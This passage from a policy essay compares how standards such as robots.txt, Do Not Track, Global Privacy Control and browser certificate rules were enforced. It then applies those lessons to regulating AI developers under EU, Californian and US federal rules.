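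Some of the disobedience may come from impostors, since a crawler states its own name and anyone can send requests as "Applebot". Kim and colleagues attribute some of the violations by otherwise compliant crawlers to this. Other crawlers may have been following an old copy of the file. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers reread robots.txt within a week, and 15 of the 47 crawlers in the last experiment never opened it. The results for strict rules also come from one website in one season. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), which reviews several such studies, describes AI crawlers' compliance as moderate and notes an argument that ignoring the file may have legal consequences.

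The crawlers that website owners disallow in robots.txt are mostly the ones that obey it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites disallowed GPTBot, while 6.0% of the sites it examined disallowed Perplexity's crawler. A dishonest operator therefore keeps access to the quarter of the most popular sites that an honest one loses, as in the safety-test game.

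Robots.txt only asks crawlers to stay away, so site owners who want more than a request have to block crawlers themselves. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu and Savage (2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many artists didn't know how to use the file or couldn't control it on the site that hosted their work. They found that reverse proxies, servers that stand between a website and its visitors and can refuse a crawler's requests, offer stronger protection. Reverse proxies have limits too, and they make site owners rely on the company that runs the proxy instead of on the crawler operator's willingness to comply.

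### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Two browser signals, only one of which is backed by a legal duty, provide the closest thing to an experiment on what law adds to a standard.

Do Not Track was a setting that made a browser add a short code to its requests, asking sites not to track the user. The W3C had a working group on it from 2011. According to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), all the major browsers came to support the signal. The advertisers who received it mostly did not honor it.

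At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of American marketing and media groups, committed to honour browser settings. Three months later Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would have Do Not Track switched on by default. The Digital Advertising Alliance (2012) objected to this "unilateral decision by one browser maker" and said it threatened free websites. Some trackers announced that they would ignore such browsers, according to the Consumer Federation of America, which noted that Do Not Track was "neither a law nor a standard". The advertisers had a point that a default setting isn't evidence of what a user wants, but they also had a financial motive, since honouring a signal sent by every Internet Explorer user would cost them more than honouring one that few people switched on.

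The alliance left the working group in September 2013. In the resignation letter, Mastria (2013) complained that after more than two years the group hadn't defined "tracking" or the harm it wanted to prevent, and that a co-chair had thrown out its procedures. The letter quotes a similar complaint about procedure from Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher who had already resigned. The group went on to write practices for companies to follow, but W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* records too little adoption to justify taking them further. Jia (2019) announced on 17 January that the group had closed.

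Global Privacy Control is also a yes-or-no signal that a browser sends. It tells a site not to sell or share the user's personal information. Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown and Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan proposed it with a group that included Mozilla, the New York Times and the EFF, according to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025). The California Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018, gives residents a right to refuse such sale or sharing, and the state requires businesses covered by the law to treat the signal as a refusal. By November 2025, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey also required businesses to honor the signal.

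| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| What the signal asks | Not to track the user, a term the group never agreed on | Not to sell or share personal information, as the law defines it |
| Browsers | All the major ones | Some, including Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo |
| What California requires of sites | To say whether they comply | To comply |
| Result | Closed for lack of adoption | 12% of sites complied in 2022, about 45% in 2024 |

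The third row shows the difference in law. California already had a statute on Do Not Track, but a site could satisfy it by announcing that it ignored the signal.

The compliance figures come from Zimmeck's group. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, visited 11,708 sites with the signal on and checked the codes that sites use to pass a visitor's choice to advertising companies. Among sites that sold or shared data and used such codes, 44% opted the visitor out in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April. Only about a third of the sites that sold or shared data used the codes, so the study can't show what the rest did. The 12% figure comes from an earlier study that used a different method, though Hausladen and colleagues still call the rise since then substantial.

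Other things had changed besides the duty to comply. The law supplied a definition, which the Do Not Track group never managed to write. By 2023 the advertising industry also had standard codes for passing on a refusal, and companies sold software that handled refusals for websites. Soltani, who helped design the signal, later became the first head of the state agency that enforces it. But fewer browsers sent the new signal than had sent the old one, so browser support doesn't explain the improvement. The law is therefore the most likely main cause, although nobody can separate the effect of its penalties from that of its definitions.

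More than half of the measured sites still ignored the signal in 2024, and an audit in April 2026 suggests that many still do. webXray, a firm whose founder used to work on privacy at Google, visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a Californian address. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) reports that Google kept tracking in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Google said the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said it needs some cookies for operations even when a user opts out. The objection has some force, because setting a cookie isn't always selling data. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that webXray also sells its tool to lawyers who sue over privacy.

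### What Californian enforcement costs a violator

California has punished a handful of companies. Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 and Disney later paid $2.75 million, according to Pixel Envy. Disney had honoured the signal only on the device that sent it, not on the customer's other devices, according to IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*. Three more cases followed in November 2026. FedEx had to pay $2.975 million, partly for ignoring the signal, according to *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), a statement from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency. Hertz paid $1.55 million, and Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, paid $910,986.

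These breaches are easy to detect. An investigator can turn the signal on, open the site and record which companies receive data. In the Polaris case, for example, the agency itself saw the site's "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracker, according to De La Torre's *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement* (2026). In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut began a joint investigation of companies that ignore the signal, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Joint Investigative Privacy Sweep* (2025).

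Fines are rare, though. In 2026 Disney, FedEx, Hertz and Polaris paid fines totaling about $8.2 million. The April 2024 crawl found 1,946 sites that used the codes and didn't opt the visitor out. If the number of offenders is still about the same, the four fines average roughly $4,200 per offending site. A busy retailer probably earns more than that from targeted advertising. The average understates the risk to large companies, which the agency is more likely to notice, and overstates it for small ones.

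Orders to change behaviour may deter companies more than fines do. Hertz now has to test every quarter, on different browsers and phones, that its opt-outs work, and publish how many opt-outs came from browser signals. The clothing company Filson persuaded CalPrivacy that it couldn't pay a fine in the millions, and was fined $217,987 instead. But CalPrivacy also ordered it to stop selling or sharing data from visitors' devices with advertising companies until it could certify that it complies, according to the agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). That order takes away what Filson gained from the violation, and it works even on a company that can't pay a large fine.

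The law also leaves the burden on thousands of websites, even though a few companies write the tracking code. webXray's engineers said that slight changes to this code would fix the failures they found at Google, Meta and Microsoft. Hausladen and colleagues similarly advise regulators to start with the biggest publishers, because these tend to use the same set-up on all their sites. An AI safety rule should put its duties on whoever can fix the most breaches with one change. This will often be a model's developer rather than the thousands of businesses that build on the model.

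From 1 January 2027 every browser in California must offer the opt-out signal, according to CalPrivacy's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026). Mondaq's *California Governor Newsom Signs Browser Opt Out Signal Bill* explains that browser makers that offer the signal aren't liable when websites ignore it. More people will probably send the signal, which will make it more expensive for websites to obey, as the Internet Explorer default would have done in 2012. This time advertisers can't lawfully ignore the signal, but more of them will decide that ignoring it is worth the risk unless the state also brings more cases.

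### Browser makers can end a certificate business

Each browser has a list of the certificate issuers it trusts for HTTPS. The CA/Browser Forum, whose members are issuers and browser makers, sets the rules for issuers. The Forum can't punish an issuer, but a browser maker can remove one from its list. Visitors to sites that use that issuer's certificates then see a full-page warning, and the issuer's customers leave.

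Symantec was among the largest issuers and sold certificates under names such as VeriSign and Thawte. On 19 January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla mailing list reported certificates that broke the Forum's rules. The investigation showed that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper supervision, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. After months of public debate, the Chrome team published a timetable in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chrome would reject Symantec's oldest certificates, issued before June 2016, in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018. Other browser makers agreed, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. Symantec chose to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, rather than rebuild it.

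In 2024 Google decided that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, but doesn't identify an attack that resulted from them. Entrust said in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) that it had misread the Forum's rules and then made further mistakes, none of them about security, while correcting the first. Chrome rejected only Entrust certificates dated after 11 November 2024, so customers could keep their existing certificates until they expired and buy the next ones elsewhere.

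A browser maker can drop an issuer that breaks the rules because the evidence is public. Issuers record certificates in open logs, where independent researchers can find bad ones. Websites can also replace their certificates quickly because many issuers sell the same thing. Google loses almost nothing by dropping an issuer, but the issuer loses most of its business. The expected penalty is therefore many times larger than anything an issuer gains by breaking the rules.

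A browser maker's power to drop certificate issuers has drawbacks. An issuer can argue its case on public mailing lists, but the browser maker decides, and Google issues certificates itself. In 2025 Chrome dropped Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* notice that year said Chrome had lost confidence in them. Chunghwa replied that it had just finished making the changes Chrome wanted, and a Taiwanese official said the matter had nothing to do with cybersecurity, Focus Taiwan reported. Safari and Edge continued to trust Chunghwa. Removal by one browser still hurts an issuer badly, because shops don't want to scare off customers who use Chrome, but it lacks the authority of a joint decision.

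### Who could shut out an AI developer

Companies that run reverse proxies for websites can already refuse AI crawlers that break robots.txt, and they lose little by doing so because the websites are their customers. But they have trouble identifying a crawler that hides its name, because it looks like any other visitor. A certificate, by contrast, carries its issuer's name in a form that is very hard to forge. A standard way for crawlers to prove who operates them would help more than a stricter robots.txt.

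The obvious candidates to enforce a standard for AI models are cloud providers, app stores and large buyers. Their commercial interests and the antitrust risk of a joint refusal could deter them, and they would also face practical obstacles that browser makers don't. A developer's test results and internal incidents are mostly private, so an outsider can't discover a breach by reading a log. Businesses also can't replace a model as easily as a certificate. A hospital that has spent a year building software around one model would have to test everything again with another, so it would press its cloud provider to keep the original available. The largest developers have their own data centres or several suppliers, so they could get around one provider's refusal. Nobody could withdraw a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

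Cloud providers could avoid some of this by doing what Chrome did with Entrust. A provider could keep running the model versions its customers already use, and refuse only versions released after a published date without a valid test result. Existing customers would lose nothing at first, but the developer couldn't sell them its next model there without a valid result. This would not be enough if an old version were dangerous, so the provider should keep the right to withdraw it immediately.

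### What regulators can do to AI developers

Governments can bind every developer that sells in their territory, including those that no gatekeeper could reach. The European Union, California and the US federal government have each tried this differently.

#### Europe: follow the standard and we presume you comply

Firms that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. A regulator who wants to act against such a firm then has to show that it nevertheless breaks the law. The standard is voluntary, but a firm that uses another method has to prove that the method is good enough, and most firms will find it cheaper to follow the standard.

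This only works once the standard exists. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the European AI committee's standards were late. A legislature that sets a duty before settling how to meet it should expect pressure to postpone it. Under the AI Act, the Commission may write common specifications itself if the standards bodies don't deliver. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can use the Code of Practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard appears.

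Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. After four months, it is too early to tell how readily the Commission will use these powers against a large company.

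#### California: keep the promises you publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage the most serious risks, including how they use national and international standards, and to follow it. The law doesn't tell developers which tests to run. Large developers must also report serious incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

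California's law trusts AI companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that AI changes so fast that a detailed rule may soon be wrong, but waiting leaves people exposed. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report adds that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

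SB 53 goes further than the state's old law on Do Not Track, because a company can't satisfy it just by stating what it does. But penalizing developers for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. A company that committed to outside testing before every release could break the law by missing one test, while a rival that committed only to "appropriate testing" complied. An open standard could reduce this problem by specifying what a framework has to contain. If it listed the dangers to address, the tests to run and the format for reporting results, the state and the press could see at once which developers had left something out.

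#### Washington: a voluntary framework with force behind it

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licence. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, treats the result as licensing in practice.

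The threat is strong because a developer that loses its best models for nineteen days loses revenue at once, and its customers may try a rival. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Internet standards were usually published but not enforced, whereas Washington is enforcing a standard it hasn't published. Developers therefore can't test themselves against it in advance, and outsiders can't tell whether the government withdrew a model because it was dangerous or because its maker was out of favour.

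### How to find the enforcement gap

Before anyone adopts a standard, its drafter can compare what it requires with what happens to those who break it. The drafter starts by describing a breach in one sentence, such as "The developer released a model without publishing the result of test T." This description works because two strangers would agree on whether the breach had happened.

Nobody could enforce the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, in its current form. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a signatory could skip testing by saying that none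 was appropriate, or keep putting off sharing alerts. The Call may still be useful as a first agreement on what to discuss. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Once the standard makes clear what counts as a breach, the drafter should write down who would detect one, who could act on it, and what the violator would lose and gain.

| | Who can detect a breach | Who can act | What the violator risks |
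|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Nobody, for most promises | Nobody | Criticism |
| California's SB 53 | Staff, and anyone who compares conduct with the framework | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | The Commission, by inspection | The Commission | Up to 3% of turnover, and limits on sales |
| US federal framework | Government testers with early access | Commerce Department | Withdrawal of the model |

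Suppose a European developer with a turnover of €10 billion could gain €50 million by skipping a required test and launching a model four weeks early. The maximum fine is €300 million. If a breach has a one-in-three chance of being discovered and the Commission acts on half the breaches it learns of, the developer has a one-in-six chance of being fined. Even at the maximum, the expected fine is €50 million, which only equals the gain, and regulators seldom impose the maximum.

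If better inspection raised the chance of detection to 90% and a larger staff let the Commission act on 80% of breaches, a fine of €70 million would be enough to deter the developer. Under SB 53, a developer that expected to gain tens of millions of dollars would come out ahead even if the state caught it every time, unless a court counted many separate violations. A developer caught breaking a published promise may also lose customers or face lawsuits, but drafters shouldn't count on that without evidence, since millions of people use sites that ignore their privacy signal.

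A drafter should repeat the calculation for the largest developer, a small one, a foreign one with no local office and one that releases its models for download, because a rule that deters one of them may not deter another. The drafter can check the guess about detection by rehearsing a breach. A volunteer company could leave a required result out of a trial report without telling the inspectors, and the standards body would record how long they took to notice.

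If violations go unnoticed, a larger fine won't help, and the standards body should change the requirement itself. Only insiders can check a rule like "Test the model adequately before release." If the rule is "Publish a signed test result, with its date and the model's version, before the model goes on sale," a journalist or a rival can check it on the day of release. Someone would still have to verify that the result is genuine, but anyone could see if it was missing.
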